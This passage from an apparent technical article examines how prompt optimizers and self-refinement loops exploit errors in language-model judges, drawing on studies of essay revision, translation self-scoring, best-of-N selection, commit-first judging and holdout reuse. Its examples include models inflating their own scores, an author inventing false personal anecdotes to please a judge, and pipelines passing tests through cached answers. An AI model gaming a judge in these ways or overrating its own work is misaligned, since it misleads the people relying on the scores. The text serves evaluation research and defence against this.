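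The 30% figure is rough. It includes the two programs that had no room to improve, which were not gaming. It excludes four programs that passed only after the task description had accidentally revealed the hidden configuration and the model had written code specifically for it. Each model was given one search per task, on one type of chip. Even if the 53 results were independent, the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 44%.

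Gallego followed up the leak with a controlled experiment. The three models repeated the three affected tasks, once with the revealing text and once without it. Four model-task pairs produced code written for the hidden configuration when the text was present, and none of those four did when it was removed, which is good evidence that the leak caused it. The effect on speed is less clear. On one task, GPT-5.5's program ran at 2.31 times the original speed with the leak and 0.68 times without it. But the other two models, which had not used the leak, did better on that task without it. Gemini's program went from 0.54 to 2.17, and Opus's went from a wrong result to 2.29. With one run per condition, differences this large can arise by chance.

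A language model assigned the causes in the table, and a second model regraded 21 programs without access to the first grades. Their grades matched on the exact category for 15 programs, and on whether a program was gamed or benign for 18. Gallego also repeated three of Opus's searches. One again produced a program that generalized. The degree-2 search again ended with a program that was faster on the known configurations and slower on the hidden one (0.89 times), though it had specialized in a different way. In the third search, the original gain didn't recur.

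Specializing can be harmless. On a hashing task, Opus 4.7 wrote and tuned separate code for each of the three widths named in the description, and the program was still 6% faster on the hidden configuration. Prompts can also specialize, with instructions such as "If the customer mentions error E24, recommend cleaning the filter." This instruction helps if E24 is among the selection questions, but does harm if the optimizer neglects other error codes to make room for it. Results from GPU programs don't show how often this happens with prompts.

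Gallego also derives how far a search could inflate its score by reusing the same test cases. Let N be the number of cases, drawn at random, and k the number of bits of feedback that the search receives. With 95% probability, the measured average exceeds the true one by no more than

r = B · √( ((k + 1) · ln 2 + ln 20) / 2N )

where B is the range of possible scores. Ten rounds with one bit each, for "better" or "not better", and three cases give r = 1.33B. That is more than the whole range, so it guarantees nothing. To bring r down to a tenth of the range would take about 530 cases. For the dishwasher company, 60 selection questions and 20 yes-or-no decisions give r = 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is a worst case, and ordinary searches should inflate the score much less. An optimizer that also receives written critiques gets far more than one bit per round, which can make the guarantee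 worthless even with hundreds of questions.

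## Refining and selecting outputs against a judge

Gallego's searches rewrote a program rather than the prompt that asked for it. Many pipelines similarly revise outputs, or choose among them, before anyone uses them. At the dishwasher company, a judge might criticize each reply so the model can revise it, or the model might write several replies and the software send the one the judge scores highest. Either arrangement is an inner loop, which runs inside the pipeline each time a customer asks a question.

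### How an inner loop differs from a rewritten prompt

An inner loop changes only the reply it is working on, while a new line in a prompt affects all later replies. If a critique leads the model to pad one customer's reply, the next customer's reply still starts from a fresh draft. But the same judge critiques that draft, which may lead to the same padding. A consistent bias in the judge can therefore affect every reply while the prompt stays the same, and the team has to keep the drafts and critiques to notice it.

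The effect lasts longer if the pipeline saves something from the loop. Wahi mentions that an exploit can carry over from one call to the next through shared memory or tuned selection settings. It would also carry over if the team added a judge-approved reply containing it to the prompt as a worked example.

Selecting among finished replies can change the output less than a new instruction can, because it only returns something the model would sometimes have written anyway. Suppose one reply in 100 has a feature that the judge overrates so much that it always wins. If the judge picks from eight replies, the chance that the winner has the feature is 1 − 0.99⁸, or 7.7%. Best-of-N can't make any kind of reply more than N times as common as it was. Neither prompt instructions nor revision has this limit, since an instruction can put the feature in every reply, and in revision the model writes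 new text in response to the critique.

A team can also use a prompt optimizer to tune a pipeline that contains an inner loop. If the optimizer and the loop use the same judge, the search selects for that judge's errors twice, first among replies and then among prompts.

### Essays revised on a judge's feedback

*Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) is an early demonstration of judge gaming in an inner loop. The experiment started from 23 personal essays for college applications. One language model acted as both author and judge, under different instructions. The judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 on a rubric that covered grammar, depth, detail and style, gave an overall score, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote the essay, and the loop continued for five revisions.

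Pan and colleagues ran the loop with GPT-3.5 and with GPT-4, and varied whether the author and the judge each saw one or three earlier rounds. The four combinations produced 92 sequences of essays per model. Human raters with humanities backgrounds then scored the essays on the same rubric. Three raters read each essay, and no rater saw two versions from the same sequence.

With GPT-3.5, the judge and the human raters gave the original essays similar scores, but the judge scored the revised essays much higher than the raters did. By the last revision, the human scores were falling while the judge's stayed high. Grammar was the only part of the rubric where both the judge's and the raters' scores kept rising. On the other parts, human scores leveled off after the first revision or fell in the last few revisions.

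Pan and colleagues also had GPT-3.5 score each essay without seeing the earlier rounds, and these scores stayed close to the human ones. But the model writing the essays never received feedback from this second judge. If it had, the essays might have drifted toward that judge's errors instead.

The gap between the judge's scores and human scores was clear when author and judge saw the same number of earlier rounds, and larger when both saw three than when both saw one. The gap was not statistically significant when they saw different numbers. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. Alternatively, the judge may give an essay credit for following the judge's own earlier advice, but that would not explain why the gap was not significant when the judge saw three rounds and the author only one. However, each combination covered just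 23 essays, so the study could have missed a moderate gap.

GPT-4's scores were also higher than the human ones, but the human scores rose again in the later revisions. Pan and colleagues think stronger models may be less prone to the problem, but that is hard to establish from two models.

One of the GPT-4 sequences shows how a reasonable critique can do harm. The judge wrote that an essay about happiness needed personal anecdotes. The author added a story about a lonely semester at college and a comforting quotation from Seneca, and the judge raised the essay's score for depth from 7 to 9. When the judge asked for more anecdotes, the author added one about a friend called Lisa, a successful lawyer. Nothing in the original essay supports either story. An applicant who submitted this essay would be making false claims, and the human raters could not have known this because each saw only one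 version.

The judge's scores were also noisy. In a GPT-3.5 sequence, the author once returned the essay unchanged, but its score for detail fell from 9 to 7.

A loop can also damage something the judge doesn't score. Pan and colleagues describe a parallel study led by Alexander Pan, *Feedback Loops with Language Models Drive In-Context Reward Hacking* (2024), in which repeated revision made tweets more engaging to simulated readers but also more toxic. The engagement score could have been perfectly accurate and still missed this harm, because it didn't measure toxicity, just as the score in Han and Kim's study didn't cover the citation rules they tracked.

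### Models that score their own revisions

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Pride and Prejudice*, measured how far models overrate their own work as they revise it. Six models translated sentences into English from Yoruba, Javanese, Armenian and Igbo. Each model listed the errors in its translation and deducted 1 point for a minor error and 5 for a major one, to a minimum of −25. It then revised the translation and kept the new version only if its own score had improved. Xu and colleagues defined self-bias as

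bias = average of (model's score − true score)

For the true score they mostly used BLEURT, an automatic metric that compares a translation with a reference, rescaled to the same range.

All six models overrated their translations. Over ten rounds, the scores that GPT-4 and Gemini gave their own translations rose, but their BLEURT scores did not improve. A graduate student also scored 50 Yoruba translations from each of three models before and after the ten rounds. The overrating grew from 8.1 to 14.6 points for GPT-4, from 9.6 to 17.6 for Gemini and from 19.6 to 21.9 for GPT-3.5, while the student's scores showed no measurable gain in quality. A single rater is weak evidence, as Pan and colleagues point out, but the student's scores agreed with BLEURT.

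The table follows one sentence, which in the reference translation is about four-month-old mice that used to have diabetes and no longer do.

| GPT-4's version | Human score | GPT-4's score |
|---|---|---|
| "four rats without diabetes that have developed diabetes" | −11 | −11 |
| "four healthy rats that have developed diabetes" | −12 | −10 |
| "four non-diabetic rats that have developed diabetes" | −11 | 0 |

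GPT-4 reversed the meaning in all three versions and ended by giving itself a perfect score.

Some of this growth would occur even if the models had no preference for their own work. The loop keeps a revision only when its score goes up, so over ten rounds it accumulates lucky scores, just as an optimizer does with prompts. Xu and colleagues don't separate luck from preference in these runs, but another of their experiments points to a real preference. They took 100 translations from a separate system and had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Gemini paraphrase them in their own style, with no selection afterwards. BLEURT scores fell, the models rated the paraphrases as improvements, and the overrating increased for all three. However, BLEURT may have penalized some paraphrases only because their wording was further from the reference.

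The refinement loop worked better when faults were easy to find. In one task, models had to write a text containing about 30 given words. GPT-3.5 included all of them in about 2% of its first attempts and about 20% by the fifth round. Its estimate of its progress rose much faster than its actual progress, which then stopped.

Accurate feedback from outside also helped. Xu and colleagues replaced the models' self-criticism with error reports from InstructScore, a feedback model with access to the reference translation. The reports gave each error's location, type and severity, but not the correction. The human score for GPT-4's translation of the sentence about the mice then rose from −11 to −2 and −1, and BLEURT rose for all three models tested. BLEURT also uses the reference, so the feedback and the test were not fully independent. Still, GPT-4 could evidently correct the sentence once the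 errors were pointed out.

### Revision by later models

Models from 2025 remained poor at finding their own faults. *RefineBench* (2025) tested 34 models on tasks with checklists of what a good answer needs. When told only to improve their answers, most showed no substantial gain after five turns. Proprietary reasoning models changed by −0.8% to +2.6%, and even the strongest models scored low, with Gemini 2.5 Pro at 31.3 points and GPT-5 at 29.1. *FinLFQA* (2025), which concerns long answers to financial questions, found that every tested model did worse when it revised its answers using its own feedback than when it answered directly.

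These results show a lack of progress but not necessarily judge gaming, since a model can fail to improve without overrating itself. They also don't apply to every model. The survey *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026) cites CURE, which trains a model to criticize and correct its own work and improves its output without an outside critic.

Outside feedback does not guarantee success either. In the *FinLFQA* experiments, criticism from a Llama model with 70 billion parameters helped a 3-billion-parameter model improve, but not a 1-billion-parameter model. *Feedback Friction* (2025) reports that models given high-quality feedback over several rounds still leveled off below the accuracy they could in theory have reached.

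The best recent results come from judges that are told what a good answer should contain. In *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave judges a rubric written for each medical or scientific question. The judge compared the answer with the rubric and chose at most three kinds of improvement from a list of eight. It then wrote its advice without access to the rubric, and the answering model revised its answer once. Scores rose in all eight settings, by 1.1 to 22.8 points out of 100.

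A separate, larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, gave these scores, so the gains don't just reflect the judge's opinion of its own advice. But this grader also worked from rubrics and belongs to the same family as one of the two judges, and Zhang and colleagues used no human raters. The revised answers probably met more of the rubrics' criteria, but the study doesn't show whether doctors or scientists would prefer them.

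### Choosing the best of several answers

Selection requires a judge to rank answers to the same question, and a judge can do this poorly even if it agrees with people overall. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had GPT-5 score four answers to each of 5,000 questions from Chatbot Arena. Its scores correlated at 0.47 with the dataset's reference scores across all answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question.

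The difference arises because some questions get poor answers from every model. About three quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores, and four fifths of the variation in the reference scores, was between questions. A judge that recognizes hard questions will correlate with the reference even if it can't tell which of the four answers is best. Landesberg measures the usefulness of selection as

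recovery = (judge's choice − random choice) / (best choice − random choice)

where each term is an average reference score. GPT-5 achieved 21%, so choosing by its score gave about a fifth of the possible gain.

Ties were part of the reason, because GPT-5 used only about 20 different values on a scale of 0 to 100 and gave both answers the same score in two thirds of comparisons. If four answers are worth 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68 and all get the same score, the software has to pick at random, which yields 0.74 on average. When GPT-5 compared two answers directly instead of scoring each separately, recovery on 7,000 pairs rose from 21% to 61%. However, some of these pairs included a deliberately bad answer, which made the choice easy, and the benefit was less consistent when choosing among four answers.

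*Time to REFLECT* (2026) reports that judges of research agents are also less accurate at picking a correct run over several flawed ones than over just one. Some drop is unavoidable. A judge that is right in 80% of pairs would pick the correct run over five flawed ones only 33% of the time if the comparisons were independent.

With more candidates, the judge's errors are more likely to determine which one is chosen. Xu and colleagues had models generate several translations, score them and choose the one with the highest score. As the number of samples rose from one to 32, the models' overrating of their own output grew from 8.8 to 20.9 points for LLaMA2-7B, from 12.4 to 18.5 for Mixtral and from 14.8 to 18.5 for DeepSeek's model. As with selection on noise, the chosen translations did not necessarily get worse as the overrating grew.

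In the experiments by Zhang and colleagues, the separate grader scored the judge's choice above a single answer in all 32 settings, by an average of 7.8 points with four candidates and 17.2 with 40. Overoptimization did not appear at this level of optimization pressure. The results are compatible because these judges again had a rubric for each question, while GPT-5 gave general scores in Landesberg's test.

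Zhang and colleagues had less success when the judge chose between unfinished answers. In this beam search, the model wrote several continuations at each step, and the judge kept those it rated most likely to lead to the best complete answer. On science questions, Llama 3.1 8B scored 55.1 without any search. With four continuations and one kept at each step, it scored 40.5 with one judge and 45.7 with the other. Larger searches reduced the loss but didn't remove it. However, the same method raised scores in most other comparisons. The judges may have been much worse at predicting how an answer would turn out than at marking a finished one.

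### A search that kept a faulty program

Gozel (2026), in *Commit-first LLM judging inherits the judge's own errors*, tested G-Eval, a common judge configuration, on code, where hidden tests can establish whether an output is right. G-Eval is a metric in the evaluation software DeepEval in which a judge follows written steps and a rubric. Gozel set it up as the documentation recommends and used Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge.

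In each of 12 rounds, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote eight programs for a small Python task, for a total of 96 per run. Half of each program's score came from visible tests, which the search could use, and half came from the judge. The software kept the two highest-scoring programs as the starting point for the next eight. Gozel counted a program as a false success if it scored at least 0.8 but failed the hidden tests. A program that passed every visible test had 0.5, so it needed a judge's score of at least 0.6 to reach 0.8.

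One task was to merge intervals that overlap or touch. The intervals (1, 2) and (2, 3) should become (1, 3), but (1, 2) and (3, 4) should stay separate because of the gap between them. The winning program's condition allowed a gap of one, so it merged them anyway. The visible tests didn't cover this case. The judge found the faulty condition and correctly described its effect, but gave the program full marks because it "correctly handles touching intervals". This is another case of misvaluation, like Wahi's judge praising the library's error handling.

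In two runs, 90 and 93 of the 96 programs were false successes. The average scores in the last round were 0.97 and 0.96, but the programs passed two thirds of the hidden checks. The error was present from the first round, so these runs mainly show a judge failing to remove a common mistake rather than a long search discovering a rare one. Gozel doesn't describe a run that used only the visible tests, which would have shown how much the judge added to the problem.

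A run with a smaller judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, suggests that the choice of judge mattered a lot. Only 4 of its 96 programs were false successes, and the search ended with correct programs. Converting Opus's score to pass or fail was not enough, because that run ended with a perfect average score but only 83% of hidden checks passed.

On a second task, parsing written durations, the two runs produced 37 and 41 false successes, but both ended with fully correct programs. Sonnet solved the other two tasks correctly from the start, so the search had no errors to favor.

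### Making the judge solve the task first

Gozel then repeated the runs with a defense called commit-first judging, in which the judge writes its own solution before seeing any candidate and accepts only candidates whose answer matches its own. Zhou had earlier tested this defense on school arithmetic. A judge told to recompute the answer with the candidate in view accepted 71.9% of wrong answers, compared with 1.2% when it had to commit first.

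The table gives the number of false successes among 96 programs, with two runs for each Opus entry and one for each Haiku entry. The last column shows how often each judge could solve the task itself, measured in a separate test.

| Task and judge | G-Eval as documented | Commit-first | Judge's own correct solutions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals, Opus 4.8 | 90 and 93 | 0 and 0 | 1 of 3 |
| Intervals, Haiku 4.5 | 4 | 0 | 3 of 3 |
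| Durations, Opus 4.8 | 37 and 41 | 50 and 75 | 0 of 3 |

On the interval task, commit-first judging removed the problem completely, and both Opus runs ended with correct programs. On the duration task it made things worse, because Opus's own solution accepted malformed durations that it should have rejected. The search was now selecting for this mistake, since a correct program failed to match Opus's solution and could lose the judge's half of the score, while a program with the same error could get full marks.

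One of the two duration runs nearly recovered and ended with 95.8% of hidden checks passed. The other ended at 66.7% while the average score was 0.99. Opus's own solution also passed 66.7%, and Gozel suggests that the programs had converged on the judge's answer. This task has only three hidden checks, so the match could be a coincidence. Zhou likewise found that committing first made a small judge worse on programming problems that it mostly couldn't solve.

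The defense also requires answers that software or a judge can check for a match. Two good replies to a dishwasher customer may differ in wording, order and detail, so deciding whether they agree takes judgment. If the company's judge misreads the manual, a commit-first version would reject correct replies.

The last column of the table suggests a cheap precaution: have the judge attempt the tasks before relying on it. Gozel asked each judge to solve all four tasks three times and ran the solutions through the hidden tests, at a cost of about 3 pence for Haiku and 15 pence for Opus. Neither judge ever solved the duration task. The results fit the pattern of failures better than the models' general strength does, since Haiku, the weaker model, was the better judge of interval merging.

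Three attempts give only a rough estimate of the success rate, though. Opus solved the interval task once in three attempts, yet commit-first judging worked in both of its runs. If Opus's true success rate were one in three, it would write a correct solution in both runs only about one time in nine. Another run might have begun with a wrong solution and ended like the duration task. The test also requires some tasks with trustworthy answers, and teams often use a judge because they lack such answers.

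Gozel's experiment is small. Only two of the four tasks left room for false successes, all the models came from one company, and several conditions had a single run. Gozel had set a rule in advance for admitting tasks, and it excluded all four because one was too easy for the model and the hidden tests for the other three were too coarse. Gozel reported all four anyway and called the rule a design error.

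The hidden tests were fairly reliable, catching 15 of 16 programs that Gozel had broken on purpose. Two checks required behavior that the task descriptions didn't mention, but removing them didn't change any of the counts of false successes. Gozel is founding a company that assesses automated evaluators, which is a reason to want independent replication. Readers can recompute the hidden-test results from the published tasks, tests and run records.

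### What evaluation software provides by default

Gozel also examined the judge prompts that come with eight widely used evaluation frameworks, including DeepEval, Ragas, LangChain and MLflow. Of 27 configurations, three were for subjective tasks where committing to an answer has no clear meaning. None of the other 24 used commit-first judging.

Nine of the 24 prompts had the judge work through the problem step by step, but with the candidate already in view. Zhou's judge accepted 71.9% of wrong answers under a similar instruction. Gozel traced all nine prompts to a single original through a typing error they share.

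Thirteen configurations give the judge a reference answer. These are probably safer than configurations without one, because a correct reference supplies information the judge may lack, though the judge can still misapply it. The audit covers only the defaults, and many teams edit them. A team that adds a commit-first step to a default prompt would still need to check whether its judge can do the task.

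## Testing whether a higher score is a real improvement

An optimizer will usually report a higher score whichever judge a team uses, so the team has to check whether the prompt has really improved. It can score the new prompt on new cases, use a different judge, compare the outputs with known answers or hidden tests, or ask people to compare old and new outputs without telling them which is which. Each check makes a different part of the evaluation independent of the optimizer. Wahi points out in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* that a second judge can reveal errors peculiar to the first but may approve a prompt that works only on the cases it was tuned on.

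The last column of the table applies the checks to the gain in Wahi's field report, where adding the judge's preferred terms raised the score from 23.1% to 80.0%.

| Independent of the optimizer | Exposes | Misses | The vocabulary gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| New cases, same judge | Lucky scores and rules that fit only the old cases | Errors the judge makes on every set | Should persist, because every explanation gets the terms |
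| A different judge | Quirks of the original judge | Preferences the two judges share | Should shrink if the second judge doesn't reward the terms |
| Known answers or hidden tests | Outputs that look good but are wrong | Anything the answers or tests leave out or get wrong | Precision in finding defects did not change |
| Blind comparison by people | Judge errors that readers can see | Errors readers can't see, and biases they share with the judge | Should be near 50% if only the terms differ |

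Wahi reports only the unchanged precision, and the other entries in that column are predictions. Precision can't fully show whether a higher score is a real improvement, because it measures whether the pipeline finds defects and not how well it explains them.

### New cases with the same judge

Wahi's largest suite had 100 contract-editing cases. The pass rate rose by 11.1 points on the 81 cases available to the optimizer and by 10.5 points on the 19 held-out cases. The held-out gain is evidence that the prompt had not merely memorized the 81 cases. But a judge decided whether each edit met a written requirement in both sets, so both pass rates could have risen because the new prompt exploited an error in that judge.

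The close match is also less impressive when counted in cases, since the gains were 9 out of 81 and 2 out of 19. Even if no held-out case got worse, 2 out of 19 is compatible with a true gain anywhere from about 1 to 33 points. Wahi considers this the only suite that supports a claim about generalization. The other holdouts have four to eight cases, so one case changes the score by 12.5 to 25 points, and suites with fewer than 20 cases have no holdout.

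Small holdouts can also cause false alarms. Wahi's software warns when the training score rises and the held-out score doesn't. If a new prompt fixes one case in ten and breaks none, the chance that the holdout shows no gain is 0.9⁴, or 66%, with four cases and 43% with eight.

Lumer, Sen and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent*, used GEPA to optimize the two prompts of an agent that searches news articles and writes reports with citations. Wrong answers scored zero, and right answers were scored on the quality of their citations, largely as rated by language-model judges. The score rose by 0.202 on the 24 cases used to choose the prompts, but by only 0.079, from 0.702 to 0.781, on 500 cases about other topics. Two more optimization runs gained 0.130 and 0.112 on the same 500 cases. The improvement in the judges' scores was therefore repeatable,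 but the selection cases overstated the first gain by a factor of 2.6.

Nearly half of the winning prompt was a list of training questions with their answers. To test whether this list explained the excess, Lumer and colleagues scored the prompt on the 24 training questions. It gained only 0.090, so they attribute the excess to luck with a small selection set and a noisy judge. But if scores varied as much as they did in the large test, the margin of error with 24 questions is about 0.13, which doesn't rule out a gain of 0.202. Better evidence is that the old and new prompts got the same share of these questions right, 92%, even though the new one contained answers to some of them.

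An average gain can also hide prompts that got worse. *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy* (2026) examined 17 optimized prompts, which gained an average of 7.9 points on validation cases and 5.2 on test cases. Of the 12 that improved on validation cases, three did worse than the original prompt on test cases.

New cases can be too similar to the old ones. *TextReg* (2026) warns that an optimized prompt may keep doing well on held-out cases from the same source but get worse on harder or related tasks. If the dishwasher company is about to launch a new machine, its holdout should include questions about that machine.

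### How repeated looks turn a holdout into a target

A holdout is independent only while its results have no influence on the prompt. Suppose the dishwasher company scores its new prompt on the 100 held-out questions, then changes a setting and runs the optimizer again because the score is disappointing. After ten attempts, it keeps the prompt with the best held-out score. The company has now used the held-out questions to select a prompt too, and picking the highest of ten noisy scores inflates the winner's score, even if neither the optimizer nor the staff ever read the questions.

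*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) also points out that each result reveals a little about the particular cases in the set, and that later candidates build on this information. Ordinary corrections for testing many candidates don't account for this, because they assume that nobody used earlier results from the same cases to choose the candidates.

Sun and colleagues tested this with a program that classifies types of forest. In each of 200 rounds, a small language model proposed up to eight changes to the program, and software compared the results on the same 2,000 examples. The researchers used a separate set of 50,000 examples to check whether each accepted change had helped. Under the worst acceptance rule, 20.7% of accepted changes did not help.

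The damage was modest, however. A rule that accepted the best-scoring change whenever it beat the current program achieved a true gain of 7.04 percentage points, and the reused examples overstated that gain by 0.43 points. This experiment had known answers and thousands of examples, so a team with 60 questions and a noisy judge would probably see a larger overstatement.

As a remedy, Sun and colleagues return nothing to the search except whether it may keep a change, and they demand stronger evidence as the search goes on. They count the cases where exactly one of the two versions succeeds. If the new version succeeds on a of these cases and the old one on b, the evidence is the probability

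p = P(at least a heads in a + b fair coin tosses)

A change passes only if its p-value is below a limit that accounts for every possible sequence of earlier decisions. In the experiment, this rule accepted no harmful changes. It accepted 3.2 changes per run, compared with 13.0 for the simple rule, but its true gain of 7.02 points was almost the same.

The rule would be hard to satisfy with a small test set. If the company tried one prompt per round and wanted at most a 5% chance of any false acceptance, the limit in round ten, after two acceptances, would be about one in a million. Even with no losses, the new prompt would have to win at least 20 cases. The rule also doesn't protect against a biased judge, because its guarantee covers only the score.

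It is simpler to evaluate held-out data only once. *Measuring the sensitivity of LLM-based structured extraction to prompt, model, and schema* (2026) describes optimizing prompts that extract data from hospital discharge notes. The researchers used 150 notes for the optimization and evaluated another 150 once, after it had ended. The two sets gave similar results, but the score measured agreement across prompts, not correctness.

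Teams that need to test more often can collect new cases. *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) requires each candidate to be final before anyone draws a fresh sample to test it. Wahi's system reuses its holdout but reads only the overall pass rate, never the individual failures. Wahi acknowledges that even this figure can leak information if it repeatedly influences which prompt to keep or when to stop. A team may therefore still need a final set that nobody has used.

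### A different judge

A second judge is most useful if it comes from another model family and played no part in the search. It can still share the first judge's preferences, as the two judges of Swiss law exams may have done, or make the same errors because both follow the same rubric or the same faulty reference answer. If a team keeps trying prompts until one scores well with both judges, the second judge becomes part of the proxy being optimized.

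Lumer and colleagues used OpenAI models for the agent, the optimizer and the judges, so they had Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, rescore 12 held-out tasks. The gain on these tasks was 0.129 with Opus and 0.069 with the original judges. They conclude that the improvement didn't depend on the judges' model family. But if scores varied as much as in the 500-case test, the margin of error with 12 tasks is about 0.18, so the result is compatible with no gain. Reliably detecting a gain of 0.079 would take about 130 tasks.

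### Known answers and hidden tests

When a task has definite answers, a team can check the outputs without relying on anyone's impression. Gozel's interval program failed hidden tests even though the judge had given it full marks. Such checks also help show where a gain came from. On 200 of Lumer and colleagues' held-out tasks, the share of correct answers rose only from 89.5% to 92.5%. The new prompt corrected 12 answers and spoiled 6, and a split at least that uneven would occur by chance about a quarter of the time. Most of the measured improvement was therefore in the citations, where the score depended more on judges.

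Known answers can be wrong, as the tax case showed, and they may not come from people. In Wahi's code-quality suite, senior engineers rated only 15 of the 54 codebases. The reference ratings for the other 39 came from a model tuned to match the engineers, so a judge that agrees with those ratings may simply share that model's errors.

A team can have an expert recheck a sample of the reference answers. The sample should include cases that count for and against the new prompt, because correcting only the answers that hurt it would unfairly raise its score.

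### Canary cases

A canary case is a test case whose reference answer a system would not produce without cheating. Wahi discovered the idea by accident when one case in a 47-case contract suite wrongly required the pipeline to report the period in a standard introduction as a fatal violation. A pipeline that didn't cheat would fail that case and score at most 46 out of 47, or 97.9%. Runs with access to cached answers scored 100%, while a clean run scored 68.1%. Passing the impossible case revealed the use of cached answers, and Wahi now plants such cases deliberately.

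The 31.9-point gap may overstate how much the cached answers contributed, because the clean run also lacked file tools, and some pipelines in the field report stalled without them. In a nine-case suite, access to cached answers raised the score from 88.9% to 100%, a difference of one case. Without a canary, that would look like an ordinary improvement.

Canaries don't detect judge gaming in general, because a pipeline can add the judge's preferred terms to an explanation, pad a reply or add headings without producing the impossible answer. Canaries can also miss selective copying. If a pipeline copies the answers to a random 20% of cases, one canary has a 20% chance of catching it, and five have a 67% chance. A pipeline that avoided copying suspicious answers could evade all of them.

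A pass on a canary can also come from an ambiguous case, a coincidence or a scoring bug, so it doesn't prove cheating. Wahi recommends reporting canaries separately from task accuracy, because including them would distort the objective. A team should also keep them out of the optimizer's feedback, because an optimizer that received the contract canary as an ordinary failure might add an instruction to report harmless periods.

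### How many blind comparisons are enough

In a blind comparison, the dishwasher company gives a technician a customer's question, the relevant passages and two replies in random order, one from the old prompt and one from the new. The technician picks the better reply without knowing which prompt produced it. If the new prompt makes no difference, the technician should pick its replies about half the time.

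Suppose technicians would prefer the new replies 60% of the time over a very large number of questions. The company wants an 80% chance of detecting this preference and a 5% risk of seeing one where none exists. The number of comparisons it needs is approximately

n = ((1.96 · √(0.5 · 0.5) + 0.84 · √(0.6 · 0.4)) / (0.6 − 0.5))² ≈ 194

The value 1.96 corresponds to the 5% risk and 0.84 to the 80% chance. Detecting a 70% preference would take about 47 comparisons, and a 55% preference about 780. With 50 comparisons, the company would detect a true 60% preference only about a quarter of the time, so failing to find a difference would be weak evidence that there isn't one. If technicians call a fifth of the pairs ties, the company needs about 243 pairs to get 194 choices.

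The formula assumes independent comparisons, and the company has only 100 held-out questions. It could have three technicians judge each one, but their verdicts on the same pair will tend to agree. If the correlation between those verdicts is 0.3, the 300 verdicts give as much information as 300/(1 + 2 · 0.3), or about 188, independent ones, which is nearly enough.

### Matching replies for length

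Suppose the company's technicians compare 200 pairs of replies and prefer the new reply in 120 of them (60%). In 160 pairs the new reply is much longer, and it wins 100 of these (62.5%). In the other 40 the replies are about equally long, and the new one wins 20 (50%). The technicians may have been responding to length alone. But the margin of error for 40 pairs is about 15 points, so the true preference among pairs of similar length could still be 60%. If only one pair in five is similar in length, getting 194 such pairs would take about 970 questions.

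Matching replies by length also changes what the company is measuring. A longer reply may be better because it includes a safety step that the shorter one lacks, and matching leaves out the questions where the new prompt added the most. The company could instead give both prompts the same word limit and generate the replies again. This keeps every question in the test, but the prompts then differ slightly from the ones the company plans to use. The full comparison estimates which replies technicians prefer in the form customers would receive, while the matched comparison helps show whether that preference depends on anything besides length.

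### When people are also misled

Length and confidence may sway people as well as judges, which would make blind comparison less reliable, and the work Zhou cites on convincing but wrong answers supports this concern. In AlpacaEval, correcting the judge's verdicts for length brought them closer to human votes. This suggests that the judge gave length more weight than the voters did, though the voters may also have given it some weight. If readers share the judge's bias, a blind comparison will make a false gain look real, and a larger sample will make the result look more certain.

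How well the intended readers' preferences measure quality depends on the purpose of the output. For a poem or a friendly greeting, they are close to what the team wants to measure. They are a poor measure of repair advice, because a customer may prefer a confident reply that omits the instruction to switch off the power. A technician can instead check each step against the manual or try it on a machine. For code, hidden tests are usually a better standard than a reader's preference, although a reviewer may still have to look for problems the tests don't cover, such as passwords written into the program.

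Experts also do better with a specific question. In the citation study by Lumer and colleagues, one author checked whether cited sources supported particular claims, without seeing the judge's verdicts. The author agreed with the judge on 80% of 45 claim-source pairs. In seven of the nine disagreements, the judge had accepted a source that was on the right topic but didn't support the claim.

This tested the judge, not the new prompt. If the new prompt produced more citations of that kind, the judge's leniency would have inflated the gain. To find out, someone would have to check citations from both prompts, mixed together and unlabeled. Preferably, a second person would repeat the work, since a single expert can also be consistently wrong.

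## Improving the judge and restricting the optimizer

A blind comparison can expose a false gain only after the search has produced it. To prevent false gains, a team can make its judge more accurate or limit what the optimizer may change. Most evidence on the two approaches comes from ordinary outputs, and much less comes from searches that could adapt to these measures.

### Six rounds with a judge of code

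In the field report, Wahi tried to correct the code-quality judge that had praised a library for discarding its errors. The judge rated 54 repositories from 1 to 5, and Wahi compared its ratings with reference ratings after each change to the judge's prompt.

| Round | Judge's prompt | Exact agreement | Repositories | Mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Original rubric | 46.3% | 25 | 0.67 |
| 2 | Tighter definitions, to reduce leniency | 44.4% | 24 | 0.69 |
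| 3 | Score caps for memory leaks | 46.3% | 25 | 0.69 |
| 4 | Instructions to verify step by step | 44.4% | 24 | 0.65 |
| 5 | Score caps for event subscriptions left open | 42.6% | 23 | 0.72 |
| 6 | Rationale before score | 51.9% | 28 | 0.57 |

Four rounds of rubric changes had no measurable effect. Round 6 kept the same rubric and changed only the output order, requiring the judge to write its rationale before its score. A language model generates text in sequence, so a rationale written after the score can't influence it. Wahi concludes that a judge can fail to apply a rubric's text but has to follow a required output order.

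The numbers support this only weakly. Each rubric change moved the count by one repository, and a rerun might do the same. The caps in rounds 3 and 5 could affect only repositories with those defects, so even a perfect rule might barely change the count. Round 6 is a single comparison, and it matched the reference on five more repositories than round 5 but only three more than the original rubric. Even if round 6 kept every match from round 5, a five-to-zero split in either direction would occur by chance one time in 16.

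*Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) compared judges that explained their verdicts first with judges that gave only a verdict. Without the explanation, verdicts generally became less consistent on an easier set of questions. On a harder set, weaker models often got worse, while a few of the strongest stayed the same or improved slightly. Having the judge write its rationale first is therefore a sensible default, but it is worth testing on the particular judge a team uses.

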